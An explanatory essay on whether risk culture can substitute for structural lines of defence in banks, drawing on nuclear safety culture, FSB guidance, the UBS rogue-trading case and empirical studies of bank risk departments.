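# Risk culture as an alternative to structural lines of defence

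## What lines of defence, risk culture and safety culture are

Lines of defence divide up the work of controlling risk inside an organisation. The first line is the people who take a risk and own it, the second is the specialists who oversee and challenge them, and the third is the internal auditors who check both. Risk culture, which is less visible, is the organisation's norms, attitudes and behaviour around noticing, taking and managing risk. Safety culture is its older counterpart in hazardous industries such as nuclear power, where the aim is to prevent accidents. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators and scholars have argued over how structure and culture are related. A bank whose staff care about risk might need fewer people to oversee them. It is also possible that oversight does not help at all if staff do not care, or that staff come to care only because they are overseen.

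### Three lines on a trading desk

At a large bank, a desk of half a dozen traders might buy and sell shares and stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows an index such as the FTSE 100). The traders and their manager are the first line of defence. They choose the positions, collect bonuses when the positions make money, and are accountable for the results.

The bank's risk department is the second line. It caps the desk's exposure, say at $100 million during the day and $50 million overnight, and compares the desk's positions with the cap every evening. If the desk goes over, a risk officer asks why and can insist that the traders sell. Internal audit is the third line. Auditors periodically check whether the caps were sensible, whether breach reports reached someone with the authority to act, and whether that person acted. They set no limits and approve no trades, and they report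 their findings to the board as well as to the executives in charge.

The division reflects a trade-off between knowing a risk well and having no stake in it. A trader knows the position better than anyone and has the most to gain from keeping it. A risk officer earns nothing from the trade but relies on reports that the traders help to produce. The auditor is the most independent of the three but usually examines the position last.

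The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the best-known description of the model, which is looser than most banks' organisation charts. It defines the lines as roles, and one team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties. Second-line staff may report directly to the board, as the law requires at some regulated financial firms, but the IIA still counts them as part of management and never fully independent of it. Only internal audit is fully independent of management, and auditors lose that independence for any activity they have recently run. When the IIA (2020) updated the model, it dropped "of defense" from the name and described the model as a way to create value as well as protect it.

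How sharply to separate the first two lines is disputed. Ashby, Palermo and Power (2012) interviewed senior risk staff at nine financial firms for *Risk culture in financial organisations* and heard that business units often captured the risk officers who sat among them. They still thought the division between the first and second lines might be unhelpful, because so much of the real work happened across it. Practitioners told FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, that problems could persist or come back when firms spread responsibility for a risk across teams in both lines and nobody was accountable for it from end to end.

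Regulators turned to culture after 2008 because banks with the right structures had failed anyway. Lehman Brothers, for example, had a high-status chief risk officer, as Sheedy and Griffin pointed out in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* (2014). The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, noted in the consultation draft of its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013) that many people saw failures of risk culture as a root cause of the crisis. In the conversations behind Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014), many senior supervisors ranked risk culture among their top priorities, though one remarked that supervising it resembled the supervision of decades earlier, which paid more attention to people than to models.

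### What Schein meant by culture

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known account of organisational culture. He defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has learned while solving its problems. Because the assumptions have worked well enough for members to trust them, they are taught to newcomers as the right way to see things.

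Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into three levels by how visible they are. Artefacts are the most visible and include the office layout, the dress code, the handbook and how people behave. The second level is stated values, which MIT Sloan describes as the reasons, or rationalisations, for members' behaviour. The least visible level is the assumptions that members rarely notice they hold, which Schein regarded as the essence of the culture.

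On the trading desk, the limit, the evening breach report and the compulsory training video are artefacts. A sentence in the code of conduct stating that no profit excuses a breach is a stated value. The assumption is what a new trader learns in the first month by watching what happens to a colleague who exceeds the limit and makes money.

Schein warned in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* that artefacts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, a large number of breach reports might come from a vigilant risk department, or from a desk where nobody minds being reported. Schein advised looking for conflicts between conduct and stated values, then finding out what drives the conduct. Nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes this advice for nuclear staff.

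On Schein's account, a group keeps the habits it has seen succeed, which makes a culture of caution hard to build. Sheedy and Griffin observed that the benefits of risk management take a long time to show and may not show at all in calm years, so staff can come to see it as a hindrance. A trading desk that ignores its limits through five rising markets can also learn that ignoring them works.

### Safety culture and risk culture

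The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The panel expanded on the idea in 1988 but did not define it until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That report defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that the safety of a nuclear plant comes before everything else and that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The agency later widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general, and ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces this wider version.

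The experts divided safety culture into a framework that managers set up and the way staff respond to it. The framework includes clear lines of authority, regular audits, rewards that do not depend on output alone and, in large organisations, an independent internal unit that watches over safety and reports to senior management. Much of the three lines model used in banks appears in that list. The nuclear definition therefore includes structure, whereas Sheedy and Griffin, writing about banks, separated structure from culture and treated policies, training and pay as outside influences that might shape culture. The question of whether culture can replace structure barely makes sense under the nuclear definition, so anyone who asks it has to say which definition they are using.

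Risk culture has a more complicated history. The Institute of International Finance, the global trade association of the financial industry, published an influential definition in 2009, which later writers give in two versions. Ashby and colleagues record it as the norms and traditions of behaviour that determine the way people in a firm identify, understand, discuss and act on risks. The FSB draft refers instead to norms that determine their "collective ability" to do so, which is close to wording that Ashby and colleagues credit to the consultants McKinsey. Every firm has some way of handling risk, good or bad, so every firm has a risk culture under the first version. The second version includes a judgement of quality, because a firm can lack the ability it describes.

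In its final guidance of 2014, the FSB described risk culture neutrally, as the norms, attitudes and behaviour that affect how aware a firm's people are of risk and how they take and manage it. It declined to prescribe a target culture. It did say that in a sound risk culture, staff notice risks that exceed the firm's risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk it has decided to accept), report them upwards and address them promptly. The FSB placed risk culture within a strong risk governance framework and never offered it as an alternative to one.

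Banking differs from nuclear power mainly in having a "risk appetite". A bank that never lost money on a loan would almost certainly be lending too little, whereas a reactor operator has no reason to want even a slightly larger chance of a meltdown. Nuclear safety experts accept that some risk always remains and that safety competes with production, but they decide in advance that safety takes priority when the two conflict. In a bank, someone has to strike a new balance for each line of business.

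Ashby and colleagues drew this as a band between too little control, which lets a firm drift towards catastrophe, and too much, which loses it the business it exists to do. They thought the debate since the crisis had focused on the first danger and neglected the second. Sheedy and Griffin doubted that banks would suffer much from excessive caution, except just after a crisis, because shareholders keep the gains from a large gamble and can lose no more than they put in. They agreed, though, that a strong risk culture need not mean a small appetite for risk. It means that staff know where the boundary lies and are committed to staying within it. A desk that never breaks its $500 million limit may have a better risk culture than one that breaks a $50 million limit every week.

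### Subcultures, and what surveys capture

Safety culture and risk culture are both parts of an organisation's wider culture, and their boundaries are not obvious. The FSB described risk culture as embedded in the corporate culture as a whole. Power, Ashby and Palermo went further in *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, the full report of the project that began with the nine firms. They called the search for a clear distinction pointless and described risk culture as only a way of looking at an organisation's culture with risk in mind.

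Power and colleagues preferred to speak of a firm's risk cultures in the plural, since a bank's retail branches may have little in common with its investment bank. They compared official inquiries into three British and American banks. Investigators blamed deviant subcultures at Barclays and JPMorgan, but at HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in the crisis, they blamed an overconfident culture that came from the top.

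Sheedy and Griffin surveyed staff in 113 business units of three large banks, two with headquarters in Australia and one in North America, and received more than 10,000 responses. In over 95% of the units, colleagues broadly agreed about what the risk culture was like, whether they thought it good or bad. Most of the variation lay between units, even between units in the same line of business at the same bank. The averages for the three banks did differ, but the researchers warned that such averages could mislead. A board that asks about "our culture" may be asking about something that exists mainly within individual units.

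Strictly, the staff in that study reported a climate, not a culture. Safety climate, the concept the researchers borrowed, is what employees perceive about how much priority their organisation or direct supervisor gives to safety, and researchers normally measure it with a questionnaire. Culture in Schein's sense includes deeper assumptions, which people do not notice and so cannot report in a questionnaire. Sheedy and Griffin conceded in a footnote that "climate" might be a better word for what they defined, which rests on shared perceptions of the priority given to risk management. They kept "culture" because the whole industry uses it.

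The distinction matters in practice because perceptions depend on people's position in the organisation. Senior staff in the three banks tended to see a noticeably better risk culture than junior staff did. A chief executive who relies on other executives' impressions will probably get too favourable a view. An anonymous survey partly corrects for this, but it records only what people notice and are willing to report. It doesn't by itself show whether their answers predict accidents or losses.

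### A limit breach at UBS

In September 2011 the Swiss bank UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader on its exchange-traded funds desk in London, had lost $2.3 billion in unauthorised trades. He had hidden the positions behind fictitious ones, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Two regulators published accounts of what happened when the desk broke its limits.

UBS had three lines of defence on paper. According to the *Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined the bank £29.7 million, the first line consisted of the desk's managers and an Operations division that checked and settled trades. Finance, Risk and Compliance formed the second line. Group Internal Audit was the third and reported to the chairman and the board's risk committee. The desk had the same limits as in the example above, $100 million during the day and $50 million overnight,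 but its own supervisor set them rather than the risk department.

Between 23 June and 15 July 2011 the desk broke those limits four times. On one occasion, according to the Swiss regulator FINMA (2012), Adoboli told his manager in New York that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million. The manager congratulated him, and only later reminded him that he needed permission to exceed the limit. According to the FSA, the manager also told his own superior about the breach. On two other occasions nobody took any specific action. UBS meanwhile gave pay rises and bonuses to a trader who had repeatedly broken compliance rules, and accepted him onto a junior management programme.

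The control in the $6 million episode had all its formal parts. There was a limit, the breach was discovered, and a manager with authority over the desk knew about it. A trader watching could still reasonably have concluded that the limit didn't matter as long as the desk made money. The FSA made much the same criticism when it wrote that supervisors had neither actively discouraged nor penalised risk-taking.

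Similar habits ran through the departments that should have caught the fraud. Operations staff saw their job as helping traders clear up discrepancies, and some of them hoped to become traders themselves. In August 2011 a junior employee in Finance let Adoboli set aside $1.6 billion of entries in the desk's profit-and-loss figures without challenging him adequately. The UBS operational risk team had already found a weak culture of challenge among control staff when it reviewed UBS's defences after the 2008 rogue trading scandal at the French bank Société Générale. In December 2010 the team recorded that communication and training had dealt with the weakness. It also decided against a suggested review of the exchange-traded funds business because internal audit had recently covered the desk.

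The failure at UBS involved faulty reporting lines as well as a bad culture. A reorganisation in April 2011 had moved supervision of the desk from London to New York, and FINMA found that warnings kept going to the previous manager, who acknowledged them although they were no longer his responsibility. From late August the system sent its reports of late and cancelled futures trades only to the traders on the desk. Better reporting lines might have exposed the fraud earlier even if the culture had been the same. JPMorgan's "London whale" losses of 2012 are a clearer example of a bad culture in a bank with a good formal structure. A US Senate subcommittee, quoted by Power and colleagues, found that staff at a bank with a reputation for first-class risk management had routinely disregarded breaches of their risk limits.

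### Three claims about culture and structure

People who hold that culture matters may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The boldest claim is that culture can replace structure. If traders could be trusted to report their own breaches and cut their own positions, a bank could do without much of its risk department. None of the definitions above goes that far. McKinsey's comes closest, since it calls risk culture the last line of defence in grave situations, but a last line backs up the others rather than replacing them. To support the claim, one would need to find organisations with strong norms and limited formal controls that do as well as organisations with strong norms and extensive controls.

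A more common claim is that culture makes structure work. Sheedy and Griffin argued that culture can make risk structures effective or ineffective, because staff decide together whether a new rule is serious or meant only to impress the supervisor. The nuclear experts likewise wrote that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. If this is right, the same limit should restrain one desk and not another, depending on how the traders and their manager interpret it.

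The remaining claim is that culture is a result of structure. The IAEA panel also held this view, saying that the key to individual attitudes lay in the practices by which managers shape the working environment. The risk chiefs whom Ashby and colleagues interviewed seem to have leaned the same way, since their culture programmes dealt more with oversight, information and enforcing limits than with changing minds. On this view, training could not have made UBS's control staff challenge traders while the bank kept promoting a trader who broke the rules. If a bank changes what it rewards and punishes, attitudes should follow without a separate campaign.

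The last two claims are compatible, and the nuclear panel held both. Replacing structure with culture is harder to reconcile with the idea that structure produces culture. If traders respect limits because a risk department has enforced them for years, a bank that closes the department still relies on that norm but no longer maintains it, and may not realise this for some time.

A single survey cannot show which of the claims is right. Sheedy and Griffin found that good risk structures and a favourable risk culture went together, and that staff in units with both spoke up more and manipulated controls less. This pattern could arise because sound structures produce good attitudes, because conscientious people build sound structures, or because employees who like their workplace rate it highly on every question.

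## The case for putting culture first

The regulators and central bankers who put culture first after 2008 still wanted banks to have risk departments. But they argued that a risk department achieves little if the bank's staff don't care about risk, so leaders have to address the bank's norms for the structure to work. William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made this case to an audience of bankers in *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (2014). He said the problems came from the firms' cultures, which their leaders had largely shaped, rather than from a few rogue traders. The Group of Thirty, whose members include former central bankers and bank executives, makes the case at greater length in *Banking Conduct and Culture* (2015), which draws on more than seventy interviews with supervisors, directors and managers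 in sixteen countries.

### Why structure might depend on norms

The argument starts from the limits of rules. According to the Group of Thirty, rules work well where the requirement is clear, a person either complies or doesn't, and a penalty is easy to apply, as with a duty to disclose commissions. In vaguer areas, people avoid rules by redefining what they are doing so that the rule no longer covers it, or by using something that one rule permits to get round another.

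One bank in the study wanted to punish staff who had broken its standards but no specific compliance rule. Its lawyers advised against it, because the employees would probably win in court. The bank went ahead and the employees did win, but its managers thought the signal to everyone else had been worth the cost. (They were judging their own policy, of course.)

Risk limits have a different weakness, which is that they ignore expected returns. The finance professor René Stulz explains in *Risk Management, Governance, Culture, and Risk Taking in Banks* that a bank would ideally weigh the expected return on every trade against what the trade adds to the bank's total risk. It can't do this in real time, because people all over the bank are taking risks at once and what each trade adds depends on all the others. So the bank caps the risk that each unit may take instead.

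Stulz gives the example of a trader who sells options too cheaply that amount to insurance against a market crash. If no crash comes, the premiums add to his bonus. If one does, the bank pays out heavily, but the trader would have had no bonus that year anyway. A limit restricts how much of this insurance he can sell, but within it he can still sell at prices that lose the bank money on average. A tighter limit would restrain him further but would also block good trades.

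Norms matter most when nobody is checking. Dudley defined culture as the implicit norms that guide behaviour where there are no rules, and sometimes despite the rules. He added that supervisors will never have enough people to find all the misconduct inside a giant global bank. His main example was LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated from figures that banks submitted. Banks were supposed to keep their traders apart from the staff who submitted the figures, but the barriers were "paper thin", and some traders and submitters colluded to move the rate in their own favour.

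Dudley said the submitter should have refused the trader's request and reported it, compliance officers should have investigated, and the bank should have fired the trader and made sure everyone heard about it. Banks can write a procedure for each step, but none of them happens unless a submitter is willing to say no to a colleague.

Dudley also argued in economic terms that someone thinking of breaking a rule weighs the likely gain against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. In a strong culture, colleagues are more likely to step in, which raises the expected penalty. The gain is also smaller, because a trader who has outwitted compliance can't brag about it. At UBS, by contrast, Kweku Adoboli's manager congratulated him on the $6 million he had made by exceeding his limit.

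The last part of the argument is that a reporting line to the board doesn't make traders take a risk officer seriously. The Group of Thirty found that first-line staff often left conduct problems for the compliance department to deal with later, when the problems might already have got worse. It advised banks to pay second-line staff enough to attract people who "can command the respect of the business". Stulz warned that once risk managers become policemen, their colleagues see them as an obstacle. Some banks in the Group of Thirty's study dealt with this by rotating staff between business and control jobs, and observed much better cooperation between the two.

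This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because it applies even where the rules are good. But much of a risk officer's standing also comes from structure. A board can quickly make formal decisions about the officer's pay, seat on the executive committee and power to veto trades. Stulz's own summary in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks* (2014), is more balanced than "culture first". He called limits essential, but said they could not be effective without the right governance, incentives and culture.

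These writers proposed surprisingly formal remedies. The Group of Thirty held that regulators cannot regulate culture, but it kept "an effective three lines of defense" as one of its four pillars, alongside senior accountability, incentives and staff development. Dudley gave much of his speech to pay and employment rules, although he concluded that regulators could not simply mandate a good culture. He wanted banks to hold back part of senior staff's pay as debt for up to ten years. If the bank received a large fine, much of the money would come from this deferred pay, including that of people who had since left, before shareholders paid anything. Staff would then have a reason to watch one another and speak up early. For young traders with little pay to lose, he suggested a register of past misconduct and a lifetime ban from finance for those convicted of crimes.

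Two years later, Dudley said more bluntly that incentives and clear accountability influence people far more than "statements of virtues and values" do (Wolfe, 2016). In 2018, he noted that the industry had not taken up his plan for a performance bond (New York Fed, 2018).

### What the 2014 guidance asks supervisors to look for

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) made the most official statement of the case in its April 2014 guidance. Julie Dickson, the Canadian supervisor who chaired the group behind it, said in the FSB's press release that risk culture had long been an informal part of supervision. She said the guidance would help supervisors form and express a view of a firm's risk culture, and intervene before bad habits became established. One senior supervisor told Tapestry Networks that the aim was to "legitimize" culture as a subject to discuss openly with banks.

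The FSB started from three formal foundations. Risk governance covers the duties of the board and the chief risk officer, and the authority and independence of risk management and internal audit. Risk appetite covers the board's written statement of how much risk the bank will accept, and the limits that follow from it. The foundation on pay requires a bank to adjust pay to reflect the risks people take, including risks that have not yet led to losses. The FSB consultation draft described these foundations as contributing to a sound culture without determining it, so a bank could have all three and still have a bad culture. The FSB still expected large banks to have them.

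Four indicators build on the foundations: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The draft called the third simply "effective challenge" and broke the four down into 33 more specific signs.

A supervisor assessing tone from the top would ask whether directors and executives behave as they tell others to, and whether they know and question the business lines that are hardest to control, such as unusually profitable ones. The supervisor would also ask how quickly managers fix the problems that auditors find, and whether the board studies near misses, including those at other firms. The FSB called the right tone at the top necessary but "far from sufficient", because the example set in the middle of the organisation matters too. Banks seem to have found it harder to set the right example there. In its 2018 follow-up, the Group of Thirty noted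 that tone from the top had received more attention than the daily example of an employee's immediate manager.

Accountability is the indicator that bears most directly on the UBS case. A supervisor would check that a breach of limits affects pay and promotion whether the trade made or lost money. Staff should be able to raise a worry about a product without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and a desk that reports a problem upwards should remain responsible for it. Under the draft, business lines, risk management and internal audit should also have clearly separate responsibilities. These are the three lines of defence, so a supervisor would look for them as part of a sound culture.

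A supervisor would judge communication and challenge by looking at how the bank makes decisions. Senior managers should regularly find out whether staff feel free to disagree. The chief risk officer should have the same stature as the heads of the business lines, and should have and use direct access to the board. For incentives, the supervisor would look beyond bonuses. Annual reviews should take account of audit results and how well a person cooperates with control staff, and the bank might consider the chief risk officer as a candidate for its next chief executive.

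The FSB told supervisors to gather this evidence from all their ordinary work, to ask why a problem had arisen as well as what it was, and to read the indicators together. The final guidance added a warning against using them as a checklist. That advice is hard to follow with 33 indicators, several of which cover only whether the bank has a "mechanism" or "process" for something. The FSB also told supervisors to consider a bank's willingness to document its culture when assessing it, which gives the bank a reason to produce documents.

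The draft reported a common opinion that weak risk culture was a root cause of the financial crisis, but the press release for the final version stated this as fact. Neither document offers much evidence for the claim, so the case needs support from other sources.

### Banks that did badly in two crises

*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011), a study of share prices, comes closest to providing this evidence. It tests whether a bank's losses in one crisis predict its losses in the next. The earlier crisis began in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, lost 44% of its capital that month, and Citigroup and Chase Manhattan lost about half their market value within two months of the default.

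Banks might have learned from the 1998 crisis. Lehman Brothers, which had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2008, went bankrupt six months after he said, "We learned a ton in '98". But a Goldman Sachs executive shaken by the 1998 crisis did persuade his firm to borrow for longer periods. If most banks had reacted as Goldman did, those that suffered most in 1998 should have done better than others in the next crisis, whereas if they had not changed, they should have suffered again.

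The researchers studied 347 listed American financial firms, mostly ordinary banks, that existed in both 1998 and 2006. They measured how far each firm's shares fell from 3 August 1998 to their lowest point that year, and the average fall was 26%. For the later crisis they measured the return from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged minus 31% a year.

Banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in the later crisis. A bank whose shares had fallen 10 percentage points further than a rival's in 1998 could expect to do 6.6 points a year worse. The link weakened by about a quarter when the researchers allowed for size, leverage (how heavily a bank relies on borrowed money) and other differences, but it remained about as strong as the effect of leverage itself. Poor performance in 1998 also predicted failure. Twenty-six of the banks, or 7.5%, had failed by the end of 2009, and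 a bank with a 1998 return one standard deviation (12.5 points) below average was 5 percentage points more likely to be among them.

The pattern appears only in crises. Returns over a similar period in 1997 did not predict losses in 2007–08, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm period from mid-2005 to the end of 2006. The pattern also comes mainly from the best and worst performers. Banks in the worst fifth in 1998 did 23 points a year worse in the later crisis than banks in the best fifth, while the fifths in between did not differ reliably from the best. With a method that gives less weight to outliers, the link was still large but was not statistically significant by the usual standard unless the researchers left out investment banks.

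### A lasting culture or a lasting business model

In their 2011 working paper, Fahlenbrach and colleagues used the name "business model hypothesis" for the idea that banks do not change. They renamed it the "risk culture hypothesis" in the published journal version. *This Time Is the Same* (Sanders 2013), a digest of that version, reports the same 347 banks and the same 0.66 points under the new name. The new name isn't wrong, because the hypothesis covers a lasting risk culture or lasting aspects of the business model. But the researchers did not measure culture, and they did not survey or interview anyone at the banks. Anyone who cites the study as proof that culture lasts is therefore relying mostly on the label.

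They did have figures on business models, and these differ a great deal. Fifty-one banks were in the worst third in both crises, where chance alone would have put about 39. Before each crisis these banks had roughly 30% more leverage than the rest and had grown faster, by 45% before 1998 and 70% before 2007. In 2006 short-term borrowing made up 18% of their liabilities, against 8.5% at other banks, and lenders can withdraw such funding quickly in a panic. None of this requires staff to have any particular attitude to risk. A bank with few depositors has to borrow elsewhere, and it can't acquire a network of branches in a year or two.

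These features explain only part of the link between the two crises. Allowing for asset growth shrank the link by a quarter, and allowing for short-term funding made no difference. Something else about the banks persisted, which may have been their culture. The researchers found no sign that it was the chief executive's personality, because the pattern was about the same at banks that had changed their chief executive as at the 43% that had not. This is equally consistent with a culture or a business model that outlasts a bank's leaders.

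Two other facts count somewhat against culture as the explanation. The link held only in the larger half of the sample, banks with more than about $2 billion in assets, even though small banks also have cultures. The study also compares whole banks, whereas Sheedy and Griffin found that risk culture varied mostly between units of the same bank. If that is typical, a trait that distinguishes one bank from another over a decade is more likely to be something head office decides, such as how the bank funds itself and how fast it grows.

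It may not be possible to separate culture from business model completely. A bank that promotes whoever brings in the most business will tend to grow fast, so its growth is partly a product of its norms. *The influence of risk culture on firm returns in times of crisis* (Bui, Fang and Lin, 2018) measured the risk culture of non-financial companies by their business model, and concluded that risk culture was the best predictor of how they fared in a crisis. Because of that definition, the finding does not show whether staff speak up or respect their limits. Testing the culture-first view would require measuring norms before a crisis and then comparing banks with similar funding and growth.

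Fahlenbrach and colleagues cautioned that some banks may have learned from 1998 and bought what they believed were safer assets, which then did unexpectedly badly in 2007. But if a lasting culture does explain the pattern, that is a problem for people who want to put culture first. The culture would have survived a change of chief executive at many of the banks and a crisis that Robert Rubin, then US Treasury secretary, called the worst in fifty years. A supervisor who hopes to change it by talking to the board would be trying to change a culture that heavy losses had not changed.

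## The case for independent risk functions

A bank's structure is easier to change than its culture, and the change is easier to verify. A supervisor can tell a bank to appoint a chief risk officer by 1 January and then easily check whether it has. Checking whether the bank's traders have started to care about risk is harder.

### Duties that outsiders can check

The US Congress relied on duties that examiners can check in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. The Act requires large listed banks to have a risk committee of the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) lists requirements that include an independent chair, quarterly meetings and a member with expertise in risk. An examiner can confirm all of these from minutes and CVs, without judging what the bank's staff believe. A bank would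 therefore find it harder to dispute that a committee is missing than to dispute a supervisor's impression that its staff are afraid to disagree.

Duties also last, because they belong to a post rather than a person. If the chief risk officer resigns, the board has a vacancy to fill, whereas the organisation chart may not show what is lost when a manager who used to ask traders awkward questions leaves. A limit stays in force through a long boom until someone with authority raises it, and that decision leaves a record. Reorganisations can still break reporting lines, as at UBS, but investigators there could at least work out who should have received the warnings.

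Structure may matter most for people whose incentives encourage risk-taking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, argued that bonuses and borrowed money tempt executives and traders to take tail risk (the risk of rare, very large losses) because it raises profits until the losses arrive. Outsiders do little to stop them. Deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue give lenders less reason to worry, and investors struggle to tell a skilled trader from one who is being paid for a risk that hasn't materialised yet. Someone inside the bank therefore has to be able to measure the risk and refuse it. Appeals to shared values probably work worst on the traders who gain most from ignoring them, but a veto can still stop those traders from taking the risk.

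A bank can meet every duty that can be checked and still give its risk officer no power. Ellul and Yerramilli made this objection their main alternative hypothesis, under which banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors but leave the real power with the trading desks. They mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, who could not restrain his superiors although he tried to alert them to the dangers of subprime loans.

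### A risk management index for 72 banks

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to test whether strong risk departments reduce risk. Together, these companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The researchers used details of each company's risk department from its public filings to build a yearly risk management index for 1994 to 2009.

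Four of the index's six parts record whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether the officer holds executive rank, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The researchers left shares and options out of the pay comparison because a risk officer with a large bonus at stake might not want to restrain risk-taking. The other two parts record whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average committee that year.

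The researchers combined the six parts into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights each part by how it varies with the others, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves. The index measures power only indirectly, mostly through rank and pay, but anyone can calculate it without access to the bank.

Risk departments grew much stronger over the period. The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008. But in about 69% of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience of the financial industry. Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.27, JPMorgan 1.18 and Citigroup 0.48. The average over the whole period was about 0.6.

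A high score does not rule out large losses. JPMorgan had the fifth-highest score in the sample before the crisis and still suffered the London whale losses a few years later.

### How much lower the tail risk was

The researchers defined a bank's tail risk in a given year as the negative of its average share return on the worst 5% of trading days. In a year of 250 trading days, that is 12.5 days, which we can round down to 12. Suppose a bank's shares fall by 10% on one of those days, 8% on another, 6% on two, 4% on four and 3.5% on the remaining four. The falls total 60 percentage points, so the average return over the 12 days is minus 5% and the bank's tail risk is 5%, or 0.05. The average tail risk in the real sample was 4.7%.

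A bank can't easily manipulate this measure, but it reflects the risks investors noticed during the year, which may differ from the risks the bank was running. A bank that sells insurance against a market crash can look safe by this measure for years before a crash.

On its own, the index had almost no correlation with tail risk. Larger banks tended to have both stronger risk departments and more tail risk, which would hide any benefit. The researchers therefore allowed for size, profitability, funding, bad loans and other differences, and compared each bank's index with its tail risk in the following year, from 1995 to 2010. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk in relative terms, equivalent to an average loss on the worst days of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. One standard deviation is slightly more than the rise in the average index between 1994 and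 2009, so the benefit is modest for a large change in structure.

The difference was larger in the crisis. Banks with an index one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Ellul and Yerramilli warned against generalising from these figures to calmer years. Banks with a high index also seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for bank size more flexibly. The study doesn't establish that strong risk departments kept banks out of those securities.

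### Did strong controls lower the risk?

Cautious banks might choose both low risk and strong controls. Ellul and Yerramilli called this the business model channel, and treated a bank's risk culture as part of its business model. If this channel explains the whole pattern, a careless bank that hired a powerful risk officer would remain just as risky. They also considered a hedging channel, in which banks that plan to take more risk build stronger controls to cope with it. This would instead make risk departments look less useful than they are, because banks with stronger controls would also tend to be those planning to take more risk.

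The two explanations imply different reactions to a shock, so the researchers looked at what banks did after the Russian crisis of 1998. Banks that were adjusting their controls to their risks should have strengthened those controls after large losses. But the banks with above-average tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk departments than similar banks over the following decade, and although the index rose across the industry after 1999, it rose no faster at these banks than at others. Some of these comparisons use only 37 to 55 banks, but they fit the finding of Fahlenbrach and colleagues that the same banks tended to do badly in both crises.

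This result is awkward for the structural view, because it suggests that a comparison between banks partly reflects their cultures. But if heavy losses don't persuade the weakest banks to build better risk departments, outsiders may have to require them to.

To account for lasting differences in culture, the researchers used fixed effects, which compare each bank only with itself in other years. A culture that never changes can't explain why a bank had less tail risk after its index rose. If such cultures had produced the link between the index and tail risk, the link should have shrunk in this comparison. Instead it more than doubled, to 13.2% lower tail risk for each standard deviation rise in the index, although the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be much smaller.

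I would not expect fixed effects to deal with a culture that changes, though.

A new chief executive who dislikes risk might appoint a powerful risk officer and cut back the riskiest trading in the same year, and the trading cuts alone might explain any fall in the bank's risk. To rule this out, the researchers needed something that strengthened a bank's risk department without reflecting the bank's own attitudes. They used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. The estimated effect was nearly the same as with fixed effects, but it was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual.

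This method, known as an instrumental variable, works only if the changes at similar banks had no other connection to the bank's later risk. That is debatable, because a 1999 law had just lifted some restrictions on what American banks could do, and banks of similar size may have moved into similar new businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that strong controls restrain risk, that changing attitudes affect both controls and risk, and that these two effects are very difficult to separate. They concluded only that changing attitudes could not explain the entire link between controls and risk. It is also unclear which part of the structure matters, because neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight had a significant effect on its own once they added fixed effects.

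### When the law imposed the structure

The Dodd-Frank Act provided a better test, because it forced some banks to adopt a structure they had not chosen. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a risk committee by July 2015, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer by January 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared the banks that had to change with large banks that already complied, and with banks just below the $10 billion threshold. Of the 120 statistical tests summarised in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), 3% showed a significant fall in risk, 14% a significant rise, and 83% no significant change. They found that risk fell after the Act passed, but they could not trace the fall to the committees or the risk officers.

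Defenders of structure can reply that the Act required banks to create these posts but not to give them power. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so differences in their index by then came from rank, pay and the board committee. A powerful risk officer may well reduce risk even if a nominal one doesn't. But this reply weakens the argument from verifiability, because a post's existence is easier to check than its power.

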